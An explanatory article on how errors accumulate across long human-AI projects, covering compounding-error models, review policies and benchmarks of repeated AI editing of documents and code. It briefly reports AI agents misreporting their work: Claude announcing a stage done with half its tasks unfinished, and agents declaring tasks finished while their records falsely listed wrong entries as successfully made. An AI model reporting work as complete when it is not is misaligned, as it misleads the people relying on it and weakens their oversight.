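# How errors accumulate in long human-AI projects, and what AI-assisted review does about them

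## Joint projects, their errors and how errors add up

People use AI systems for single questions and for long projects, such as a report that goes through thirty drafts, a program that grows by one request a day, or a calculation with a hundred intermediate results. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text and code on request, often with tools for opening files and running commands. A person requests a step, the model does it, the person reads some or all of the result and asks for corrections, and the corrected version is the starting point for the next round. Mistakes can enter in any round, and later rounds build on the ones that people and machines don't catch.

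An *artifact* is the document, codebase, dataset or calculation that the person and the AI pass back and forth. In *delegated work*, the person hands over a multi-step task and checks little between the steps. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated delegated work with long series of document edits in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They point out that people who delegate may lack the expertise or time to review what the model changed.

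### What a long project looks like

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, gives an unusually full account of one such project. He spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 as it worked through a calculation in quantum field theory. He limited himself to text prompts and edited no files directly. The plan had 102 tasks in seven stages, and the paper went through more than 110 drafts.

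A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and each new session starts with an empty context. Schwartz therefore had Claude keep a tree of text files, with one summary for each stage and one detailed file for each task. Claude read its earlier summary before each new task and wrote a new one afterwards. Schwartz says this helped enormously. However, if a summary contains an error, the next session takes it in as part of the project's record. When Schwartz had Claude compare the draft paper with the task files, Claude often found formulas that did not match.

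Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied a harsher version with no person involved. They cut the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Ten coding agents (models that edit a codebase and run programs in it) worked through the chains. For each request, the agent started a new conversation and worked on the code left from the previous request, and nobody told it whether its earlier work was right. Tests hidden from the agent recorded what had gone wrong and when.

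### Kinds of error

Some errors are noticed at once. When Claude finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and announced that it was ready for the second, Schwartz pointed out the other seven. An *undetected error* is a mistake in the artifact that nobody has noticed yet. Project managers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In *The rework cycle*, Cooper (1993), who had analysed dozens of large development projects, called it "undiscovered rework", meaning tasks that contain errors but that everybody counts as done. Months or years can pass before such an error is found at a later stage, and by then it has spread to the work that depends on it. In a companion article, Cooper gave the example of a project that its managers report as 90% complete when it is really 70% complete.

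Errors also differ in how much later work depends on them. Claude got factors of 2 wrong when it normalised its plots, and it left in what Schwartz calls "zombie sections", forgotten passages from earlier drafts. These errors are local, so a reader who finds one can fix it and move on. But the factorization formula was the paper's central equation, and every later calculation followed from it. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked natural enough that Schwartz also missed the error at first. Any simple count of errors, including the counts below, gives both kinds the same weight.

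Either finding an error or repairing it can be the harder job. Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was the problem, but the repair took one prompt. Told to derive the faulty component again from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it. In software, the repair can be harder. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) covers coding agents working on bugs that require changes in several separate places in the code. Twelve bugs remained unsolved, including seven where the agents had located the fault but could not repair it.

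A *review pass* is one complete check of an artifact, or a stated part of it, by a person or an AI system. Its *detection rate* is the share of errors it finds. A *false alarm* is a reported error that does not exist, and a *side-effect error* is a new error introduced by a correction. In *self-review*, the model that produced the work checks it with no new information. An *independent check* uses other evidence, another method or another reviewer, so the author's mistakes do not determine which errors it misses.

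### The chance that nothing goes wrong

Suppose each step of a project goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then all n steps succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1%, this probability falls below 50% at step 69 and is about 37% (0.99^100) at step 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws an encouraging conclusion from the rule, which people usually cite as bad news about long tasks. Once steps are fairly reliable, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases the length of task that can be completed. Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps that can be completed with a 50% chance of no errors, from about 69 to about 138.

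The formula gives the probability that no step went wrong. If step 12 misplaces a decimal point and step 15 corrects it, the finished work is sound, but the run still counts as a failure. The formula therefore describes the finished work only when errors are never repaired.

In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents failed at 3 to 6% of requests. Multiplying the success rates over 20 requests predicts that 29 to 54% of runs will be flawless. The measured share of runs in which every request passed its tests and no earlier test ever broke was close to this, at 28% for the worst agent and 56% for the best. But the share of runs whose *final* code passed every test was 10 to 15 percentage points higher for each agent, because some faults disappeared along the way without a reviewer or feedback.

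A second benchmark, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), shows a wider gap between predicted and actual pass rates. In it, 19 models carried out simulated office jobs by sending requests to web services, in chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates for each subtask alone gave a predicted rate of 41.4% for 20 subtasks, but the models actually passed 74.4% (both figures leave out chains that no model could pass). Wan and colleagues offer two likely reasons. Grading covered only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on, so a model could skip or get wrong other intermediate steps and still pass. Failures also clustered, since a model that handled the early part of a simulated world tended to handle the rest. The first reason partly reconciles the two benchmarks, because multiplying the rates predicted the results well in the benchmark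 where every step counted, but not in this one, where mainly the outcome did.

A weaker part of the rule is n, the number of steps, because it isn't clear which steps to count. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong colleague. At a 1% error rate per step, the chance of a run without errors is 37% if n is 98 and 98% if n is 2. They also note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. Since the length of a run depends partly on its errors, it makes little sense to treat n as a fixed input.

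### A stock of errors

Once errors can be repaired, it is more useful to ask how many the artifact contains at a given moment. A small stock model can be used to calculate this number from the rates at which errors are introduced and repaired.

Each step adds *a* new errors. A review pass finds a share *d* of the errors in whatever it examines, and somebody corrects them. A share *c* of those corrections creates a new error. If the examined part holds E errors, the pass finds dE and the corrections put cdE back, so the pass removes a net share

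r = d(1 − c)

of what it examines. Cooper drew much the same picture with pools and pipes, including the awkward loop in which rework itself needs reworking.

This example uses the round numbers a = 2, d = 0.5 and c = 0.1 for a project that runs for 20 steps. Then r = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so a pass leaves 55% of the errors it examines.

Without review, errors accumulate at 2 per step and reach 40 after 20 steps. If somebody reviews only the newest step each time, each step leaves 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 errors behind. The total still grows with every step, but at about half the rate, and reaches 22 after 20 steps.

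If somebody reviews the whole artifact after each step, the stock after a pass is 0.55 times the sum of the old stock and the 2 new errors. That gives 1.1 after the first step, then 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2. The stock stops rising when a pass removes as many errors as a step adds, which happens at

a(1 − r)/r = 2 × 0.55/0.45 ≈ 2.4.

At that level there are 4.4 errors just before each pass. The pass finds 2.2 of them and the corrections add 0.2, so each pass removes a net 2 errors, the same number the next step adds.

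| Errors left after | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Material read over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 20 | 40 | none |
| Newest step only | 5.5 | 11 | 22 | 20 steps' worth |
| Whole artifact, every step | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 210 steps' worth |

The reviewer is equally good in both reviewed cases, but the number of times each error is reviewed differs. An error from step 3 that is missed in that step's review stays for good if reviewers read only the latest change, whereas reviewers who read the whole artifact each time can still catch it at steps 4, 5, 6 and so on. A single full review after step 20, with none before it, also leaves 22 errors, because each error is again reviewed only once.

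As the last column shows, rereading everything after each step takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth of reading, more than ten times as much as reading each change once. One compromise is a full pass after every fifth step, which takes 50 steps' worth of reading and leaves about 11 errors. That is half as many errors as change-by-change review leaves, for two and a half times the reading. However, errors can then stay in the artifact for up to five steps before anyone looks, and other work may come to depend on them.

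Reviewing only the newest change also misses errors that a step introduces into older parts of the artifact, and the total of 22 leaves these out. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16% of the best coding agent's patches and 37% of the worst agent's broke at least one test in the existing suite. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23 to 43% of runs, usually a test for one of the agent's own earlier requests. If a quarter of the new errors in the worked example land in older parts that the reviewer of changes does not read, the total after 20 steps rises from 22 to 26.5, while the total under whole-artifact review stays at 2.4. Agents seem unlikely to catch these errors unprompted, because *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that as runs grow longer, they increasingly patch locally and do not recheck their assumptions as a whole.

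### What the model takes for granted

The model's tidiness comes from its assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal more than others.

The share c of repairs that create a new error has fairly little effect in the model. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues judged at least 14.8 to 24.4% of sampled fixes incorrect, a looser category than creating a new error. The fixes were made by human developers to large operating systems after release. In *Beyond Accuracy*, one agent, Qwen Code, introduced new failures in 41 of 396 attempted repairs, or 10.4%. Setting c at 0.24 raises the whole-artifact level only from 2.4 to 3.3, while lowering the detection rate d from 0.5 to 0.2 raises it to about 9. Another 58% of Qwen Code's repairs ran but improved nothing, whereas the model assumes that every error found is removed.

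The rates are also constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this was close to the truth for AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks. The results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task, which is the (1 − p)^n rule in continuous time and gives each agent a half-life. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had given up the idea. An analysis by Gus Hamilton, using a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall, had found a falling rate for every model tested. For an agent that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 25% success at two hours and 93% at six minutes, while Hamilton's typical curve implies about 35% and 84%.

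How far this applies to a single project is less clear. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would bend it in the same direction even if the rate within each task stayed constant. Cuadron and Gupta followed the same chains from start to finish and found that the failure rate per request did not fall. A constant *a* is still a defensible first guess for a project that runs as a series of requests.

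The weakest assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, one of the earliest models of software reliability, relies on it too. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure and that removing a fault adds no new one. Later modellers dropped the second assumption as unrealistic and built models of "imperfect debugging", several of which appear in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020). *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) replaces the first assumption with its opposite, in line with engineering experience, that a program has a few faults that often cause failures and many that hardly ever do.

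Suppose that in the worked example the average detection rate stays at 0.5, but half of the new errors are easy (a pass finds 90% of them) and half are hard (a pass finds 10%). Review of the newest step still leaves 22 errors after 20 steps, because each error is checked once and the average detection rate hasn't changed. Whole-artifact review leaves 8.8 errors, up from 2.4, and the number is still rising slowly. Nearly all of the 8.8 are hard errors. Repeated passes remove the easy errors and then find little, which is one reason to expect each further check to find fewer errors.

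The model leaves out false alarms, which count against the more thorough policy because a reviewer who rereads everything has more chances to change something that was already correct. If a review pass introduces one error for every twenty steps' worth of material it reads, the stock of errors under whole-artifact review is about 4.5 after 20 steps and does not level off, because each pass reads more than the last. False alarms have less effect under review of changes, where they raise the stock from 22 to 23.

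In the model, existing errors also don't cause new ones. In a real project, a wrong formula leads to further wrong results, so *a* should grow with the number of errors already in the artifact. If each of those errors causes an average of 0.05 new errors per step, 20 unreviewed steps end with 66 errors instead of 40, and change-by-change review ends with 29 instead of 22. Whole-artifact review ends with 2.6 instead of 2.4, because it keeps the number of existing errors small.

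## What repeated AI editing does to a document

To measure how much damage twenty edits do to a real document, researchers need a correct final version to compare it with. Writing that version by hand would require an expert in every field the test covers. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using reversible edits. If a model performs an edit and then its exact inverse without error, the result matches the original document, so the original can serve as the answer key. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back to see what changed.

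### One ledger, ten round trips

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including Python code, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. A model first receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into one file per expense category. A new session, with no memory of the first, then receives those files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in chronological order. Neither instruction mentions that the edits should cancel out. The two edits make one round trip.

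The next round trip starts from whatever ledger came back. It might convert the amounts to euros and back, or split the entries by the person reimbursed. A full run has ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody checks or corrects anything along the way. The Hack Club ledger has ten different pairs of edits. Most documents have fewer, so the model repeats their pairs in a new order.

Each document is a few pages long, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). With each instruction, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need. For the ledger, these include the organisation's chart of accounts and its reimbursement policy.

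After every round trip, a program written for that domain breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original to compute a *reconstruction score* from 0 to 100%. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it at all.

The score measures how much of the document survives both edits, so it can miss a mistake in one of them. If the model files a hotel bill under software when it splits the ledger, the merge can still put the bill back in its place by date, and the score stays at 100%. The program also checks the document only after both edits, so it can't identify which one caused an error.

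A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The model being tested had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them, but only part in 16.7%. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Scores after 20 edits

None of the 19 models kept the documents intact. After 20 edits, the average loss was about 50% across all the models and 25% for the best three. The table shows the scores of six models. Its last column, explained below, counts the runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

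| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

A model's performance on a short test is a poor predictor of its performance on a long one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after the first round trip and almost 16 points apart after the tenth.

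Scores also differ widely between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python was the only domain where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, science and engineering documents scored 97.3% on average and everyday documents 89.9%.

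Splitting, merging and sorting items into categories, as in the ledger task, did more damage than local changes to the text, although the correlations were weak. Tasks that needed one kind of operation scored 94.0% on average, and tasks that combined five scored 82.6%.

### Most of the loss comes from a few large failures

Although the average score fell smoothly, most of the loss came from occasional large drops. In individual runs, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly in some round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Drops of at least 10 points made up 81% of all the losses for GPT 5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for the weakest model. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the paper compared the process to saving the same JPEG image again and again, which is wrong for these tests because it implies a small loss each time.

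An average score of 71.5% therefore describes few of the documents that GPT 5.4 produced. In 45% of its runs, no round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more. The other 55% had at least one drop that large, and the large drops in those runs totaled about 48 points per run on average (26.4 points per run over all runs, divided by 0.55). The same calculation gives about 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 38% of its runs had a large drop. Gemini did better than GPT 5.4 mostly because fewer of its runs had large drops.

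This matters for anyone who uses a model's first few results to decide how closely to supervise it. After the first round trip, 86% of GPT 5.4's runs had not had a large drop. A person who checks that result carefully, finds nothing wrong and stops checking has good evidence about the first two edits but little about the other eighteen. It also matters for the stock model, which counts every error as one, because a single bad merge can damage dozens of ledger entries.

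Models damage documents either by leaving things out or by getting them wrong. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document before and after editing, in the 38 domains where such a count made sense. Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 entries and a score of 70%. Of the 30 points lost, 5 are deletion, for the missing entries, and 25 are corruption, for entries that are present but wrong. Deletion made up 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22 to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

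The count can miss deletions, because a model that drops ten entries and invents ten others appears to have deleted nothing. A second analysis labelled failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28 to 43% of failures. In both analyses, corruption accounted for a larger share than deletion for the strongest models. Corruption is also harder to notice, because a file looks the same when a third of its amounts have changed, whereas losing a third of its entries makes it visibly shorter.

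Automatic comparison has trouble with this kind of damage too. GPT 5.4's ratings of how well pairs of documents matched correlated only moderately with the domain programs' scores (0.63 overall and 0.47 for documents of similar length). AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because these still looked similar to the originals.

### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding over a long interaction. The data support this if "compounding" means only that losses keep adding up. In a test of four GPT models over 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, and none of the four models levelled off.

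GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the document in its first round trip. If the loss had compounded at a constant rate, as the term usually means in finance, about 56% (0.943^10) would have been left after ten round trips, but 71.5% was left. The loss per round trip, as a share of what remained, fell from 5.7% in the first to 3.2% in the fifth and 0.8% in the tenth. All 19 models ended with more of the document than they would have if their first round trip's rate of loss had continued.

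Losses slowed down on average, whereas they would speed up if errors accumulated in a third sense, with each error making further errors more likely. Some errors clearly caused trouble later, though. Among edits from round trips that scored below 20%, the AI judge classified 8% as impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed the material the instruction referred to. A little of the damage was also reversed. GPT 5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but its net loss was 28.5, so it regained about 4 points.

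The slowdown has at least two causes, and neither is very reassuring. One is that some documents are more fragile than others. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a large drop. If the risk had stayed the same for every document and every round trip, 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did. Fragile documents probably fail early, so the ones that remain are sturdier and the average risk falls, as happens with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

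The other cause is that the edits repeat. In a side experiment with one set of documents from each of 50 domains, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% after performing the same edit and its inverse ten times, but at 66.9% when it rotated through different edits. The two scores were almost equal after the first round trip, so the gap developed later. A model that completes an edit correctly once will usually do so again, but each new kind of edit introduces new ways to fail.

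People working on a real project seldom ask for the same edit ten times. Laban and colleagues expect that losses would have been larger if each document had gone through ten different edits. The flattening late in the curve is therefore partly a result of the test's design, and a project whose requests keep changing may lose content at a rate closer to that of the steep early part.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

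Longer documents scored lower after repeated editing. Laban and colleagues took one document from each of five domains, cut it down to six lengths, and kept the edits the same. After 20 edits by GPT 5.4, the 1,000-token versions scored 91.4% and the 10,000-token versions scored 59.9%. Five documents at each length is a small sample, and the early scores are uneven. After one round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token versions.

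Each additional 1,000 tokens in a document lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Length therefore does more damage the longer the work goes on, but there is no sign that the damage accelerates, although Laban and colleagues say that the effect "snowballs". If length took off the same number of points in every round trip, its effect would be ten times as large after ten, and it was only about five times as large. Length still matters, since 10,000 tokens is only about 7,500 words and many reports are longer.

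The irrelevant files had hardly any effect at first. After the first round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.7% without them and 94.3% with them, a difference that would look like noise in a short test. After the tenth, it scored 77.8% without them and 71.5% with them. Removing the files raised the final scores of the other three models in this comparison by between 3 and 8 points. Giving a model only the files it needs is an easy precaution, although it recovers less than a quarter of GPT 5.4's loss.

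### Would better tools prevent it?

In the main experiment, the models had no tools. They read the files and wrote out complete new versions, so they could change any line, including lines unrelated to the edit. Software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools (a *harness*) could prevent this, for example by letting the model change one line without rewriting the rest.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with the harness than without it, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3% instead of 71.5%. For the three newer models, nearly all of the difference was already there after the first round trip. This looks more like a one-time loss from using the harness than an extra loss with every edit.

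In the Hacker News discussion, the developer Simon Willison objected to this experiment because reading a whole file and writing it back is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert specific text, and he expected that an experienced engineer could get better scores by improving the harness. He thought results like these depend more on the harness than on the model.

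He is right that this harness was basic, as Laban and colleagues say. But the models could have moved ledger entries unchanged with a short Python script, and GPT 5.4, which relied on code for 45% of its edits, still lost as much as before. Replacing small pieces of text helps most when an edit is small, and many of the benchmark's edits rearrange the whole document. The experiment shows that adding basic tools isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much a good harness would reduce the loss.

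Another commenter argued that a person who had to retype an entire document with each edit would damage it more than a model does. That may be true, but DELEGATE-52 has no human comparison group, so its scores don't show whether models do this job worse than people.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to the debate caused by the DELEGATE-52 paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure task success, user satisfaction or a model's overall ability. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no figures for how much.

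Some features of the test probably make the losses look larger than they would be in normal use, especially the simple harness and the fact that nobody reads the results. Others make them look smaller, because real documents are often longer, real projects often go on for more than 20 edits, and people give vaguer instructions than the benchmark does.

The method also can't measure requests to improve the writing, which are among the most common. "Make this clearer" has no inverse, so Laban and colleagues had to exclude such edits. Several people in the Hacker News discussion complained that each AI rewrite loses a little more precision and nuance. That is plausible for prose, and the JPEG comparison may fit prose better than it fits ledgers. The benchmark found that losses come in rare, large drops, but it tested precise edits of mostly structured documents, so this finding may not hold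 for repeated rewriting.

### Damage inside office files

*DOCOPS*, a second benchmark (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tests some of what DELEGATE-52 leaves out, including better harnesses and the hidden structure of office files. It gives agents 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, ranging from a single edit to workflows that draw on several documents. A program then opens the finished file and checks that the requested change is there and that specified other parts are still intact. A human checker agreed with the program's verdict on 122 of 128 sampled results.

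The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding harness Codex with additional written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. The harness made a large difference, as Willison would expect. The same model passed 13.8% with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4% with a plain command line and 64.8% in Codex without the additional guidance. Even the best combination failed about a third of the tasks.

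Longer tasks were much harder. Averaged over the harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of single edits and 23.7% of workflows across several documents. Excel declined the most, from the easiest format for single edits to the hardest for longer workflows within one file. In those workflows, the average pass rate over all models and harnesses was 5.8% for Excel and 23.3% for PDFs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the parts of a file depend on each other. Spreadsheet formulas refer to other cells, so a local mistake can spread through the workbook, while the pages of a PDF are largely independent.

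Some agents lost track of the document as a whole. In a PDF, for instance, they carried out each page edit but left outdated or misplaced pages in the final file. In other cases, the agents destroyed structure that a reader doesn't see. One PowerPoint table looked updated, but the underlying table had not changed correctly.

The most common failure was that the agent accepted a result that looked right without checking how it was produced. In one task, the agent has to enter the total maintenance cost in a spreadsheet, which comes to 9,125. An agent that types 9125 into the cell fails, because the cell should contain a formula. The typed number is correct until somebody changes one of the expenses. The total is then wrong, and a person looking for the cause will probably start with the latest change instead of the edit that removed the formula.

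Jiang and colleagues ran each task once from a clean, artificially constructed file, so their results don't show how such damage builds up over many rounds. But they do make it unlikely that the losses in DELEGATE-52 are only a product of its simple harness. The two benchmarks also miss different kinds of damage. DELEGATE-52 uses plain text files, so it can't test for damage to hidden slide layouts or native tables. In DocOps, the checking program can miss damage it wasn't built to detect. In one case, an agent reordered the slides correctly and passed, even though it had also changed the dimensions of the whole presentation.

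### Newer models

Scores on DELEGATE-52 have risen quickly but unevenly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. Most of that gain had come by April 2025, when GPT 4.1 reached 49.5%. GPT 5 scored slightly lower four months later, at 48.3%, and the next 23 points took another seven months. A further gain of that size would bring the score to about 95%, still short of the 98% that Laban and colleagues require for readiness.

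The newest models in their comparison date from early 2026, before GPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both appear on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a different benchmark, which tracks how code quality declines over a series of checkpoints in 36 programming problems. On the strictest of its three solve rates, the best results were 16.3% for GPT 6 Astra and 14.3% for Opus 5.5. These results can't be used as reconstruction scores, because a model can fail to solve new programming problems and still leave existing material intact.

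## Why an early mistake survives later steps

In DELEGATE-52, every edit began in a new session, so a mistake could reach later edits only through the files. In most real projects, a mistake can persist in more ways. It can remain in the conversation, which the model rereads before each reply, in the notes the model writes for its later sessions, or in the artifact that later steps build on. It can also be an assumption that shaped the work at the start and that nobody has thought to question.

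Later steps reuse tables, half-finished code and stored hypotheses as if they were correct, so mistakes in them carry forward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* calls this "history error accumulation". A data analysis that uses the wrong column throughout can still be consistent, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions won't find any.

### Errors in the conversation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, uses a task that needs almost no skill to study errors in the conversation. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

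Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

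The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because models learn by predicting how a text continues, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a page full of them.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better with histories that contained mistakes. The remedy that worked was "thinking", in which a model trained to do so writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

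Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that thinking gives less protection when the error is in a draft of the same piece of work. They gave 11 thinking models problems that such models solve only some of the time, with one or two wrong solutions to each, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics, 60 problems in all.

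| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, even though its model family had ignored its own errors in the running totals. This is probably because the prompt made the models engage with the wrong draft. Revising a document or a program is more like this than like adding up numbers.

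Cheng and colleagues also labelled the draft as wrong and warned the models not to copy its answer. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made from scratch were. Some models that had correctly identified the draft as wrong still did not recover. The strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics.

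### Cleaning the record while the error remains

Removing old mistakes from the conversation can make new ones less likely, but it does not correct the results that were built on them. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. Even so, if the latest running total is wrong, the next one will be wrong too.

Cleaning an agent's history can even make matters worse, according to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point. For each task, the grid stayed the same, but the new model received one of four versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unsolved slots, usually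 including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

| History given to the new model | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original, plus a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten history contains the right answer, yet it led to worse results than the original. Perhaps the new model treated the slot as finished and didn't return to it. That can't fully explain the loss, because about two thirds of it fell on other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

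A summary that describes a failed step as done would leave the next session in the same position. This mismatch between the record and the actual work also arises without any editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered.

A second experiment varied what the record reported about a change to a database and whether the change was really there. When the change was missing, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks to 28%, from 45% with a true report of failure. When the change was there, a false report of failure cut the share to 38%, from 49% with a true report of success. False reports of failure also caused new errors. In tasks where the change was an added row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again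 in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

The helpful note in the first experiment contained the right answer, which a worried user often doesn't have. In a separate test, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right value had no clear effect. A note with only the right value led to a gain of about 12 points.

### Defective code in comments

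Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment instead of deleting it. These lines don't run, but a coding assistant still reads them. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the disabled lines contain a defect. They removed a known defect from each of 1,000 Python samples and asked two assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to fill the gap. They then repeated the test with the defective lines restored as a comment, at 11 positions around the gap. A scanning program checked whether the defect had returned.

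Without the comment, between 394 and 589 of the 1,000 completions had the defect, depending on the tool and model. Adding the comment raised that number by 21 to 25% on average. The largest increase was 58%, from 416 to 658, for Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comments containing harmless code of the same length caused fewer defects than those containing defective code.

When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each comment, the assistants still produced more defects than they did with no comment, so they must have completed the pattern themselves rather than only copying it. However, the samples came from popular public repositories, and the fragments may have helped the models recall code from their training data.

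Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced defects by only 5 to 22%. This range understates the instruction's effect, because many of the defects would have occurred even without the commented-out code. Of the additional defects that code caused, the instruction removed about 55% in Copilot and all in Cursor with GPT-4o, but less than 30% in either tool with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

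Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily influenced. Huang and colleagues found disabled code in 85% of the 6,403 repositories they examined. In a long project, commenting out a bad function leaves an example of it for every later session. Deleting the function is safer, and version control keeps a copy.

### Must errors grow exponentially?

Some critics conclude that language models can't do long work reliably. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model is *autoregressive* if it produces text one token at a time, each based on the ones before. The argument applies the (1 − p)^n rule from the first section to single tokens. It assumes that each token has a chance e of leaving the path to a correct answer, and that the model can never return to it. If e were 1 in 1,000,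 only 0.7% of 5,000-token answers would be correct.

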